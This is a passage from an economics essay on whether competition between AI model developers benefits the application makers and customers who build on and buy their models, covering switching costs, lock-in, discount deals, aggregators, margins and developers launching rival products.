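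Staying with the same developer also costs money. Developers eventually retire closed models, although Demirer and colleagues find that this happens less often on OpenRouter than one might expect. An application maker whose model is being retired has to adjust its prompts and rerun its tests whichever model it chooses next. If moving to the same developer's new model costs $60,000 and moving to a rival's costs $100,000, the extra cost of switching developers is only $40,000.

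### What companies do in practice

In the Azure records that Demirer and colleagues studied, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most companies with several models still used one of them for over 90% of their usage, though a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues think most companies were experimenting with other models rather than relying on different ones for different tasks.

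But Azure's customers mostly used OpenAI's models, so many of the companies with several models were probably using several from OpenAI, which gives them no leverage over OpenAI. For example, a company halfway through replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o would count as having several models.

*The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* (Iwuozor, 2026) reports more recent figures from the accounting-software company DualEntry. Among DualEntry customers that buy AI, the share paying only one AI vendor fell from 50% in March 2024 to 20.8% in March 2026. But the percentages are consistent with samples of about 14 and 24 companies. The vendors also include products such as Cursor and Perplexity, so a company that pays for both Claude and Cursor may not be able to replace one with the other.

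In OpenRouter's data, which cover many developers, customers mostly switched between models from the same developer. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. The release of Claude 4 Sonnet had a similar effect. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, no competing model lost much use, so the new model seems to have attracted mostly new work.

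The rise of xAI's coding model didn't cause an immediate drop in the use of other models. In a fast-growing market, a developer can gain a lot of market share without any customer leaving a competitor. Lisk (2026) finds in a New York University thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, that weekly usage tripled in the six months to February 2026. Competition for new work can hold down list prices for everyone, but it doesn't protect existing customers who each negotiate their own prices with the developer.

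In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025), one of Demirer's co-authors, studied OpenRouter usage from January to April 2025. Customers adopted good new models within weeks, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google hadn't been known for leading models before. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens against $3) and scored better on a coding benchmark (72.9% against 60.4%). Gemini's usage limits during its trial period explain some of this. Fradkin suggests that Claude may also have had qualities the benchmark missed, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools.

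He also finds that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code each used a mix of models. Users of these apps can choose the model themselves, so the mix may reflect differences in preference between programmers more than individual programmers using several models.

Lisk measured how strongly customers respond to price. Prices of individual models hardly changed in his data, so he grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked each product's average price. When a product's price rose by 10%, its use fell by about 8%. Use of a typical rival rose by about 1.3% if both were open-weight or both closed, but by less than 0.1%, about a fifteenth as much, if one was open and the other closed.

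The 8% figure is sensitive to how much AI use Lisk assumes takes place outside OpenRouter, and it rises to 11% under another plausible assumption. A group's average price can also fall just because customers choose its cheaper models. The gap between open and closed models is more robust, but his method divides models only in that way, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between cheap and expensive models. His data also end before the price war, and OpenAI's worry about DeepSeek in the summer of 2026 suggests that more customers were by then willing to move from closed to open models than his results imply.

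Technical lock-in can't explain much of the loyalty to Claude on OpenRouter, because customers there can change models by editing the model name. Real differences between models, or satisfaction with Claude, explain it better, at least among programmers. Customers also show some inertia, since many kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet came out at the same price. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the models differ in ways benchmarks miss, but customers might also have stayed to avoid repeating their tests. People who choose OpenRouter probably care more than most about being able to switch, so companies elsewhere may be more tied to their suppliers.

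### How experience with one model makes leaving costlier

An application maker can become tied to a developer without any contract or exit fee. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-period economic model of how this happens. In the first period, only one developer sells a model. The application maker adapts it to a product and, as people use the product, learns where the model fails and which prompts work. In the second period, a rival developer enters the market. The earlier experience makes the first developer's next model cheaper to adapt, but not the rival's.

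The first developer also decides how open to be. Openness here includes documentation, software tools and downloadable weights, anything that makes a model easier to adapt. More openness means more use now, and so more experience with the developer's model. But some of the same material also makes a rival's model easier to adapt. If both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the application maker stays when

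*k × Q ≥ η*

where Q is the work it put into the product in the first period (which in this model equals how much people used it), k is how much that use taught it about this particular model, and η is the developer's openness in the first period. The application maker stays if its experience is worth at least as much as the help that public material gives it with the rival's model.

The developer has three sensible strategies. It can charge a high price, be fully open and let the customer go later. It can charge a high price but limit openness to keep the customer. Or it can charge a low price so that the application maker builds up a lot of experience. In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, the application maker earns 5 per unit of use, the developer can charge 2.5 or 0.5, and full openness is 1.5. Their formulas give these results:

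| Strength of learning (k) | First-period price | First-period openness | Supplier in second period | Application maker's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | Rival | 35.5 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | First developer | 19.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | First developer | 40.5 |

The application maker does worst in the middle row, where its experience is valuable enough for the developer to try to keep it, but not enough to win it over with a low price. In the last row, it is the most tied to its supplier and also earns the most.

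That last result depends on Xu and colleagues' assumptions that the rival always charges the low price and that learning is never strong enough for the first developer to keep its customer while charging the high one. With stronger learning or no rival, the developer could charge little at first and raise its price once the application maker depended on it. They also assume that the competing models are equally capable and that the application maker doesn't think about future lock-in when deciding how much to invest.

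A high value of k isn't inevitable. Test cases and user corrections are useful with any AI model, whereas a feel for one model's quirks isn't. In a version of Xu and colleagues' theoretical model where some experience carries over to the rival, the first developer finds it harder to keep the customer. They suggest measuring k by giving teams different amounts of practice with one AI model, then comparing their costs on the same new job. Until somebody does this, their theoretical model explains how lock-in could arise but not how strong it is.

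### The moves and discounts of 2026

Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic. But Anthropic would renew an earlier discount only if Replit committed to spending more, while OpenAI offered over 30% off on a contract worth more than $100 million a year. At 30% off, $100 million buys model use that would cost about $143 million at list price, and saving $43 million a year would justify far more than a few days of engineering. Replit also seems to have moved to OpenAI gradually. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August Replit had already chosen Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, for a new free mode, partly because of Luna's 80% price cut.

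Rippling, which makes human resources software, also shifted much of its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI. In May, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the work of several hundred engineers and OpenAI's handled 16%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. By late October, OpenAI had 52% and Anthropic 18%. Rippling's chief executive said OpenAI was cheaper. The engineers already used both companies' models, which must have made the change easier. But Rippling's own staff use these tools, and replacing the model inside a product that customers rely on could be harder.

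Other buyers have moved less. Atomicwork, which automates IT support, is using free credits to train new engineers on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. It still expects to spend about $2 million on Anthropic's Claude Code this year and less than $300,000 on Codex. A discount on models can also tie a buyer to the developer's other products. OpenAI offered the online school DataCamp 40% off its models on the condition that DataCamp also use Codex instead of Claude Code. DataCamp's chief executive thinks the savings on its own product could reach 80–90%.

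All these accounts come from one article in The Information about customers leaving Anthropic, so they don't show how common such moves are. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% between the second and third quarters. *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* (Bratton), published by The Information in July, reported that Claude Code's lead was hard to overcome even though customers' costs had surged. Higher bills alone apparently didn't make many companies leave, but a large discount from a comparable competitor persuaded some to.

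Anthropic's hard line on discounts suggests that it expected most customers to stay. It misjudged Replit, but it may have been right about smaller companies, which can't offer a developer $100 million a year and mostly pay list prices. A very large buyer can go further and replace its suppliers' models with its own. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft did this for some features of its apps in July.

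The third premise therefore holds best for big buyers and for makers of coding products, which have several good models to choose from. Small application makers can usually change models too, but they gain mainly from public price cuts that developers make to win larger customers. There is too little evidence to say whether the premise holds for products that depend on heavy fine-tuning or strict security reviews.

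### Aggregators and their new owners

An aggregator gives an application maker access to many developers' models through one connection, so the maker can switch between them without setting up a new connection. The maker still has to adjust its prompts and repeat its tests. Using an aggregator also means that another company handles the maker's customer data.

Aggregators help small companies most. OpenRouter's 5.5% fee is $5,500 on $100,000 of model use, which is probably less than the cost of building and maintaining connections to several developers. On $100 million it would be $5.5 million, enough to pay for a team of engineers, and a company spending that much can negotiate its own discounts. Aggregators also let developers and inference providers reach thousands of small customers without persuading each one to sign up, which makes it easier for newcomers to compete.

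Stripe, which processes online payments, confirmed in August 2026 that it was buying OpenRouter but didn't disclose the price. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. OpenRouter had raised money at a valuation of $1.3 billion only months earlier, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026).

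Stripe's main business is payments, so it has less reason than a model developer to favor a particular model. In *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, Albergotti (2026) expects that routing requests between models could become a commodity under Stripe, and sees that as part of the acquisition's purpose. This would fit Spolsky's argument about complements, because Stripe processes more payments if cheap routing helps more AI companies grow.

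Application makers risk becoming tied to the aggregator instead. PYMNTS's *Stripe Doubles Down on AI With OpenRouter Deal* (2026) notes that Stripe could combine OpenRouter with Metronome, its software for billing customers by use. An application maker could then buy model access, measure its customers' use and collect their payments through one company. It could still change models easily, but to leave Stripe it would have to replace all three services at once.

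An owner could also change how OpenRouter directs traffic. Many customers let its software choose which provider runs their model, and Stripe could favor providers that pay it. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. This raises a similar concern, because Nvidia would gain from promoting models that run best on its chips. For now, application makers that dislike how OpenRouter treats them can use a competitor such as Vercel's gateway or connect to model developers directly.

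## Whether application makers or their customers keep the gain

How much of a saving on model prices an application maker keeps depends largely on how many other companies get it too. Replit's discount from OpenAI could be worth about $43 million a year, and most of its competitors don't have a similar one. A public price cut, by contrast, reaches all of them on the same day, along with anyone thinking of starting a rival product.

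*Pass-through* is the share of a cost change that an application maker passes on to customers through its prices. If model fees fall by $10 per customer and the product gets $7 cheaper, pass-through is 70%. The single application maker in the earlier four-case example passed on half of the fall in model prices. In Cournot's version, where n companies each choose how much to sell, pass-through is n/(n + 1), so four companies pass on 80% and nine pass on 90%.

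Those percentages are for a fixed number of companies. But cheap models make it easier to run a competing product, so new companies are likely to enter the market.

### Cheap models let rivals in

Suppose again that customers buy Q = 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. Each application maker pays w dollars for the model access in each unit. It now also has a fixed cost of $100, for engineers and an office, however much it sells. If its competitors sell R units in total and it sells q, its profit is

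*(100 − R − q − w) × q − 100*

This is highest when q = (100 − R − w)/2. With n identical companies, R is (n − 1) × q, and solving for q gives

*q = (100 − w)/(n + 1)*

The product's price is w + q, so each company earns q dollars on each of its q units, or q² before its fixed cost. New companies enter as long as q² is above 100, so entry stops when q is 10. At that point n = (100 − w)/10 − 1, which is three companies when the model costs $60 and seven when it costs $20.

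The product costs $10 more than the model, at $70 in the first case and $30 in the second. Consumer surplus is half the number of units sold times the gap between $100 and the product's price. It rises from ½ × 30 × $30 = $450 to ½ × 70 × $70 = $2,450.

| Stage | Model price | Application makers | Product price | Profit of each after fixed cost | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | $60 | 3 | $70 | $0 | $450 |
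| Just after it | $20 | 3 | $40 | $300 | $1,800 |
| Two newcomers have entered | $20 | 5 | $33.33 | $78 | $2,222 |
| Entry is complete | $20 | 7 | $30 | $0 | $2,450 |

The three original companies do well for a while because they pass on only 75% of the price cut. Once four more companies have entered, they all pass on the full cut and none makes a profit. How long the original companies do well depends on how quickly newcomers can build a product and find customers. Prototypes that cost $55,000 suggest that building, at least, can be quick.

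The market would look healthy from outside because the number of companies and the total units sold have both more than doubled. But total revenue is still $2,100, so a boom in AI start-ups is poor evidence that application makers are keeping the gain.

The last four companies to enter also have mixed effects. They raise consumer surplus by $650 but reduce the original three companies' profit by $900, and each newcomer spends $100 building something customers could already buy. If the products differed, customers would at least get more choice for that money.

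### What lets a company keep the gain

Suppose one company has customer data or a private discount that saves it $10 per unit. Ordinary competitors still enter until the price is $10 above their own cost, so if the model costs $20, the product sells for $30. The company with the advantage spends only $10 per unit, so it earns $20 on each of the 20 units it sells, for a profit of $300 after its fixed cost.

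However, it would also have earned $300 when the model cost $60, so cheaper models don't make its edge more valuable. Some edges lose value as models get cheaper. A company that needs a sixth fewer tokens than its competitors saves $10 a unit when the model costs $60 but only $3.33 when it costs $20, and its profit falls from $300 to about $78. A percentage discount like Replit's also saves less when list prices fall.

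An application maker gains from a general price cut only if something keeps newcomers out. The original three companies in the table would each have kept earning $300 if no new competitors had entered.

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj ask whether a company can control the knowledge behind its product, and whether competitors also need *complementary assets*, the other things it takes to bring a product to market. They expect tight control of these assets to produce a concentrated industry in which newcomers have a subordinate role. They focus mainly on model developers, but the same reasoning applies to application makers, whose prompts and features are usually easy to imitate.

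Regulatory approval is probably the clearest barrier. A company that wants to compete with an approved diagnostic tool may have to run its own clinical study first, however cheap the model is. Approval can also make it harder to change models, since the maker may have to retest the product.

Established companies have an advantage in distribution. A payroll software company with 20,000 customers can offer them all an AI assistant in its next update, while a start-up has to find and persuade each customer. Where distribution determines which products succeed, application makers as a group may keep much of the gain, but the start-ups among them may not.

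Customer data helps protect an application maker when it contains information the model lacks, such as which clauses a law firm's partners always strike out. It helps less if the next model makes fewer of the mistakes the data was used to correct. Workflow also protects a maker, because a firm that keeps its templates, approvals and records in one product would have to retrain its staff to leave. New customers have no such ties, so competitors can still force down the price of new contracts.

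Users pay for these barriers. With three protected companies the product costs $40, compared with $30 after free entry.

### Usage fees and access fees

Developers don't have to charge only by the unit. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a developer without rivals that can charge two fees. Companies pay a *usage fee* for each unit they produce with AI and an *access fee*, a flat amount, for using the model at all. Each company sells a somewhat different product at a fixed percentage above its marginal cost, and new companies enter until profits are zero. This leads to two formulas:

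*price = μ × (labor cost per unit + usage fee)*

*number of companies = (1 − 1/μ) × S/(F + φ)*

Here μ is the markup (1.25 if companies charge 25% above cost), S is consumers' total spending on these products, F is each company's own fixed cost, and φ is the access fee.

Suppose μ is 1.25, S is $10 million and F is $100,000. Companies apply their markup to the usage fee, so an extra $1 in the fee adds $1.25 to the product's price. The usage fee doesn't directly affect the number of companies, which is 20 without an access fee. An access fee of $100,000 cuts that number to ten but doesn't change the product's price. Having half as many products to choose from hurts customers as much as a 19% price rise.

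The developer can raise its fees only until companies would do just as well without AI. Suppose making a unit takes $15 of labor without AI and $8 with it. If the developer charges no access fee, it can set the usage fee as high as $7 per unit. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $4.61, companies gain from using AI, but the developer can take that gain by adding an access fee of up to $100,000 per company.

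| | Usage fee | Access fee | Product price | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | none | $18.75 | 20 |
| Usage fee only | $7.00 | $0 | $18.75 | 20 |
| Usage fee capped | $4.61 | $100,000 | $15.77 | 10 |
| Rival developers with a cost of $1 | $1.00 | $0 | $11.25 | 20 |

The cap makes the product 16% cheaper, but the loss of variety exactly offsets this, leaving customers no better off than without AI. A cap on the access fee would similarly lead the developer to raise the usage fee. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator would need to restrain both fees. Competition between developers can restrain them without a regulator, since a rival can undercut either fee. In the last row, the product costs 40% less than without AI, and customers still have all 20 products to choose from.

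The table holds wages and incomes constant, but Athey and Scott Morton let them change. In their full model, AI replaces some workers, who then move into other jobs and lower the wages there. Those workers can end up worse off even if AI is cheap. The developer is also foreign, so its fees leave the country.

Ordinary per-token prices are usage fees, but large contracts are starting to resemble a mix of usage and access fees. Anthropic has been trying to move big customers into multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend in return for lower token rates, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). For a company that wouldn't otherwise buy that much, the minimum works partly like an access fee. A small application maker that can't commit to the minimum pays the higher rate, which makes it harder to compete with a large one. Still, usage-based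 charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

### When tougher competition makes products worse

The application makers in these examples compete on price or variety, but none can pay to improve its product. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, two application makers can improve their products by paying a single developer for fine-tuning, and tougher price competition leads them to buy less of it. Customers may then get a cheaper but worse product.

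Policies that increase price competition, such as making sellers show the full price upfront, help users only when computing power or data preparation is expensive. Presumably application makers do little fine-tuning in that case, so users have little quality to lose. Tougher competition on quality, which a regulator might encourage by banning exaggerated claims about AI products, always helps users.

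| Change | Users | Application makers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Gain only if computing or data preparation is expensive | Can gain | Can lose |
| More quality competition | Gain | Lose | Gains |
| Cheaper computing | Gain | May lose | Gains |

Application makers can gain from tougher price competition, probably because they spend less on trying to outdo each other. The last row counts more against the fourth premise, because it means that application makers can lose when the cost of supplying AI falls. If fine-tuning gets cheaper for two rivals, each may have to do more of it just to keep up.

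These results come from a market with two application makers and one developer that does all the fine-tuning on its own machines. The results could change if newcomers entered the market, or if application makers had the additional choice of fine-tuning an open-weight model elsewhere.

### How much developers have handed over

Application makers and their customers can share only the gain that developers give up. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it was still keeping a lot of the gain in 2026. The accounts became public on 26 October, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing.

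Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, according to Kahn. That is a gross margin of about 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The single developer in the four-case example, which charged $60 for something that cost it $20, had a margin of only 67%.

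The margin is much lower if costs include the computing that Anthropic uses to develop new models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total computing expense for the half-year, and subtracting all of it from revenue leaves 45%. This may be why PitchBook (2026), which worked from computing data before the public filing, estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter.

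The 85% figure better indicates how far prices could fall in a price war, because a developer gains from any sale that brings in more than it costs to serve. The 45% figure is closer to what Anthropic can afford over several years, since it has to keep training new models to stay in business.

Anthropic's finances improved quickly before the price war. Parekh calculates from the prospectus that the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter. If competition had been forcing Anthropic to pass on all its savings to customers, its finances could hardly have improved so much.

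In the third quarter, Anthropic's computing costs rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Sacra's figures, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and had $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

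Anthropic's operating margin, excluding donations and payments in shares, fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That was higher than the 11% Anthropic had given prospective investors before the filing.

Nolan also reports that lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, only about 3.4% of what it would otherwise have earned. The fourth-quarter figure will probably be larger, because Claude Opus 5.5 was released at a lower price nine days before the third quarter ended. But until September, high computing costs had reduced Anthropic's profits far more than the price war had.

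OpenAI's investors may have paid for some of what its customers gained. Its audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of the accounts. However, much of that spending went on developing future models.

### What application makers' margins show

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, is one of the few independent application makers that publish accounts. Its gross margin fell from 73% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the first quarter of 2025. In its filing, Duolingo attributed the fall mainly to the cost of AI features in its most expensive plan. Most of its subscribers didn't have that plan, so the effect on a product built entirely around a model could be much larger.

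Investors' surveys cover more companies, but nobody audits the answers, and the firms that run the surveys invest in AI companies. Bessemer Venture Partners, in *The State of AI 2025*, put gross margins at about 25% for the fastest-growing AI start-ups and 60% for a group growing more steadily. Software executives surveyed by ICONIQ, another investment firm, reported an average gross margin on AI products of 41% in 2024 and expected 52% in 2026.

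Rising gross margins might not support the fourth premise, because margins can rise without any increase in profit. In the free-entry example, when the model cost $60, each application maker earned $10 on a $70 product, a gross margin of 14%. When the model cost $20, each earned $10 on a $30 product, a margin of 33%. Profit after the fixed cost was zero in both cases.

Business failures can also raise the average margin. Suppose ten companies have an average margin of 40%, and three of them, with margins of 5%, go out of business. The average for the other seven is 55%, even though none of them has improved. Surveys rarely include companies that have closed, and the ones most hurt by new competition are the most likely to be missing.

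On this evidence, the fourth premise probably holds for application makers that have a real barrier against newcomers. For others, it probably holds only until competitors catch up. The margin data are too limited to show how many companies are in each group.

### From flat prices to usage-based prices

How an application maker bills its customers can determine who benefits first from a cut in model prices. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot charged a flat monthly fee, and Microsoft reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average user and as much as $80 on some heavy users, according to 许. On 1 June 2026, all Copilot plans switched to billing by token use, and a $19 subscription now includes $19 of use.

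If a programmer pays a flat $19 a month and uses $99 of model access, Microsoft loses $80. If model prices halve, Microsoft's loss shrinks to $30.50 and the programmer still pays $19, so Microsoft keeps the whole gain and pass-through is zero. With usage-based billing, the same price cut lowers the programmer's bill from $99 to $49.50, so pass-through is 100%.

The switch also moves the risk of heavy use to the customer, and that risk is large for coding agents. 许 reports from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Code costs employers an average of about $13 per developer per working day. That comes to around $270 a month, fourteen times the price of the Copilot plan, and few flat subscriptions could stay viable with many customers who use that much.

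Application makers that bill by use can earn less after a price cut if they charge a percentage markup. Zed's 10% markup earns it $1.60 on $16 of Claude usage. If Anthropic cuts that price by 20%, the same usage costs $12.80 and Zed earns $1.28. Its customers would have to use 25% more for Zed to earn as much as before. Cursor doesn't add a markup to the Claude usage it sells on individual plans, so it has no markup income to lose.

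The old Copilot losses also complicate estimates of what customers have gained from rivalry between developers. When a programmer paid $19 for $99 of model use, Microsoft covered the difference. Once that subsidy ended, the programmer's bill could rise even as models got cheaper.

### Estimates of what users gain

The best-known estimate of consumer surplus from generative AI comes from the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who published it in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. They offered people varying sums of money to give up their AI tools for a month and found that people would need $98 on average. For the roughly 82 million American adults who used such tools, this adds up to about $97 billion a year, many times what the developers earned from these users.

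The estimate is probably too high as a measure of willingness to pay, because people usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. But it leaves out businesses, which are now among the heaviest users. A law firm that saves time with Harvey may also have to pass some of the saving on to its clients, who wouldn't appear in a survey of AI users.

The $97 billion measures the value of having AI tools at all, which is much more than the value of competition between developers. In the free-entry example, users already had a surplus of $450 when the model cost $60, and the other $2,000 came from the price cut. Many people in the experiment used free chatbots directly from developers such as OpenAI, so much of their gain didn't depend on application makers.

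## When model developers sell competing products

People who use ChatGPT or Claude directly don't need an application maker. More people may do without one as models improve and developers launch more products of their own. The claim that rivalry between developers benefits application makers therefore depends on the first half of its fifth premise, that developers don't take over the application makers' markets.

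Model developers could compete with the products built on their models in two ways. *Absorption* happens when the model alone learns to do what a product did, so that the product no longer adds much. This can happen without any developer intending it. *Entry* happens when a developer launches a rival product, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with tools for legal and financial work, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

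### When the plain model catches up with the product

Suppose a customer has 100 tasks a month, each worth $1 when finished. A model developer's plain assistant costs $20 a month and finishes 60 of them. Another company's product built on the same model finishes 85, because its maker wrote careful instructions and added software that checks the answers. The product adds $25 of value, so the customer will pay up to $25 more for it, or $45 in all. Serving the customer costs the product's maker $30 a month.

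The developer then releases a better model. The plain assistant now finishes 90 tasks and the product finishes 95. The product has improved, but it adds only $5 of value over the assistant. Nobody will pay more than $25 for it, so its maker loses $5 on every customer.

A different upgrade could widen the gap. If the plain assistant improved only from 60 tasks to 65 while the product went from 85 to 98, the product would add $33.

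| | Plain assistant finishes | Product finishes | Product adds | Highest price for product | Left for its maker | Customer's gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 60 | 85 | $25 | $45 | $15 | $40 |
| Upgrade narrows the gap | 90 | 95 | $5 | $25 | −$5 | $70 |
| Upgrade widens the gap | 65 | 98 | $33 | $53 | $23 | $45 |

The customer gains $30 a month from the upgrade that ruins the application maker, compared with $5 from the other upgrade.

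Products that make up for a model's weaknesses are the most likely to be absorbed into later models. A tool that splits long contracts for a model that can read only a few pages at a time has no purpose once the model can read the whole contract. The same goes for a library of clever prompts once the model understands plain requests.

As models improve, the gap between a product and a plain assistant is more likely to widen if the product gives the model access to records and the authority to act. For example, software might handle an insurance claim in ten steps, from looking up the policy to paying the customer. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the software completes about 60% of claims without a mistake. At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. A plain assistant gains almost nothing from the same improvement because it has no access to the insurer's records and no authority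 to pay anyone.

Many products have both features that better models may make unnecessary and features that are more likely to last. Harvey's software splits a lawyer's question into sub-tasks, but a future model might do this just as well on its own. A model can't learn a law firm's templates and approval rules from general training, so the parts of a legal product that manage them should last longer.

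Changing suppliers doesn't protect a product against absorption, because the product's customers can buy the better assistant no matter which model the product runs on. Application makers need fast progress for the first premise to hold, but fast progress also brings absorption sooner.

### Why price competition could push developers into products

A model developer can make a basic assistant more capable by connecting it to a company's records. Narayanan and Kapur think developers will do this and much more, because Bertrand competition would keep them from earning back their investment by selling model access alone. Developers can escape that competition by getting close to a monopoly on models or by selling something that customers find harder to compare and replace.

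Narayanan and Kapur consider a monopoly unlikely, because one developer's AI would have to start improving itself so quickly that no other company could follow, which they call highly implausible. That leaves selling products as the way for model developers to earn high profits. Narayanan and Kapur point out that business software has had gross margins of 75% or more for decades, while most builders of infrastructure have ended up with thin ones. When computer hardware became a commodity, IBM turned itself into a services company and eventually sold its PC division to Lenovo. Telephone companies tried a similar move but failed, and ended up carrying the data while internet companies earned the profits.

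Some model developers already earn substantial revenue from their own products. ChatGPT has long brought in more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualized revenue of $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion three months later, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest driver of the company's growth.

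Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue is less clear. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $14 billion in February, which would make Claude Code's share about 18%. It also cites reports from the spring that put the share between 50% and 60%. By then Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion, so Claude Code's revenue would have had to grow roughly tenfold in a few months. Growth that fast seems doubtful, though Claude Code's share had probably risen.

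Developers, sometimes together with consulting firms, are also sending engineers to redesign customers' work around AI. The most ambitious step is to sell an agent as a "digital worker" that joins a team. Narayanan and Kapur think Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major developer. A company selling these agents competes for the money its customers spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software.

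Developers are selling their own products, as Narayanan and Kapur predict, but the timing only partly fits their explanation. Anthropic launched Claude Code in early 2025, when it was spending far more on computing than it earned and clearly needed more income. When it moved into law and finance in the first half of 2026, its gross margin was about 85% before research costs. Price competition hadn't forced it out of selling model access, though it may have expected trouble later.

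It may also have wanted the application makers' share of the profit. In the earlier example with one developer and one application maker, the developer would double its profit by selling the finished product itself, so it has a good reason to enter even if nobody is undercutting it.

Selling their own products protects model developers from price competition only if those products don't become interchangeable as well. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell similar coding agents, competition can push down the price of coding agents too. Narayanan and Kapur's argument therefore depends on lock-in, which makes it hard for customers to switch products.

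### The kinds of lock-in developers could build

Narayanan and Kapur describe several sources of lock-in, and they are candid about how weak some of them still are.

| Source of lock-in | Why a customer would stay | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The product has built up memory, documents and workflows | Most company data sits in other firms' systems, and open standards could make agents replaceable |
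| Ecosystem | Other companies have built useful add-ons | OpenAI's GPT store failed, and Claude's plugins are too thin to hold anyone |
| Commercial terms | Multi-year contracts, prepaid credits and bundles | Large buyers insist on being able to leave, and regulators can easily spot such terms |
| Behavior | Staff know one tool, lose the skill of working without it or grow attached to it | Little is known about how strong this is |

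Embedding matters most to application makers because they also rely on it to protect themselves. If a law firm kept its templates and approvals in Claude rather than Harvey, Anthropic would have that protection instead of Harvey. A digital worker could make switching even harder, because it would learn things about a company that nobody had written down, and the company would lose that knowledge if it replaced the worker.

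Attachment to a model is an unusual source of lock-in. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until it brought the model back. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that reputation may be a more ordinary source in professional work. Clients often can't tell whether legal advice was good, even afterwards, so they choose lawyers by reputation. Companies may choose AI for writing and judgment in the same way, in which case a cheaper rival would win few of them, even if switching were easy.

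Companies could also become locked in by letting a developer train on their data, because the developer's product would then get better at their kind of work. Most companies have refused so far. But one willing customer in each industry might be enough to get the developer started, and that customer's competitors couldn't prevent it.

A developer with locked-in customers could charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint that its agent resolves. This pricing alone wouldn't keep customers from leaving, but it would let the developer collect more of what its product is worth. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect such pricing soon. Developers can't yet measure results inside other companies, and a fee per complaint would tempt customers to combine several problems into one complaint and developers to close complaints without resolving them.

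### Established software firms already have the customers

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with established software companies to sell AI products to offices. Microsoft can put its Copilot assistant into Microsoft 365 and Google can put Gemini into Workspace, so many companies get an assistant with software they already pay for. Narayanan and Kapur see this as a serious disadvantage for independent developers, because the bundled assistant appears to cost nothing extra. Salesforce, Workday and SAP hold much of the data that a useful agent needs, and they have little reason to give developers easy access to it.

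If this objection is right, established software firms benefit, and so do their customers, who have one more vendor to choose from. But a start-up could easily lose its market to Microsoft instead of Anthropic.

### Developers need application makers' revenue

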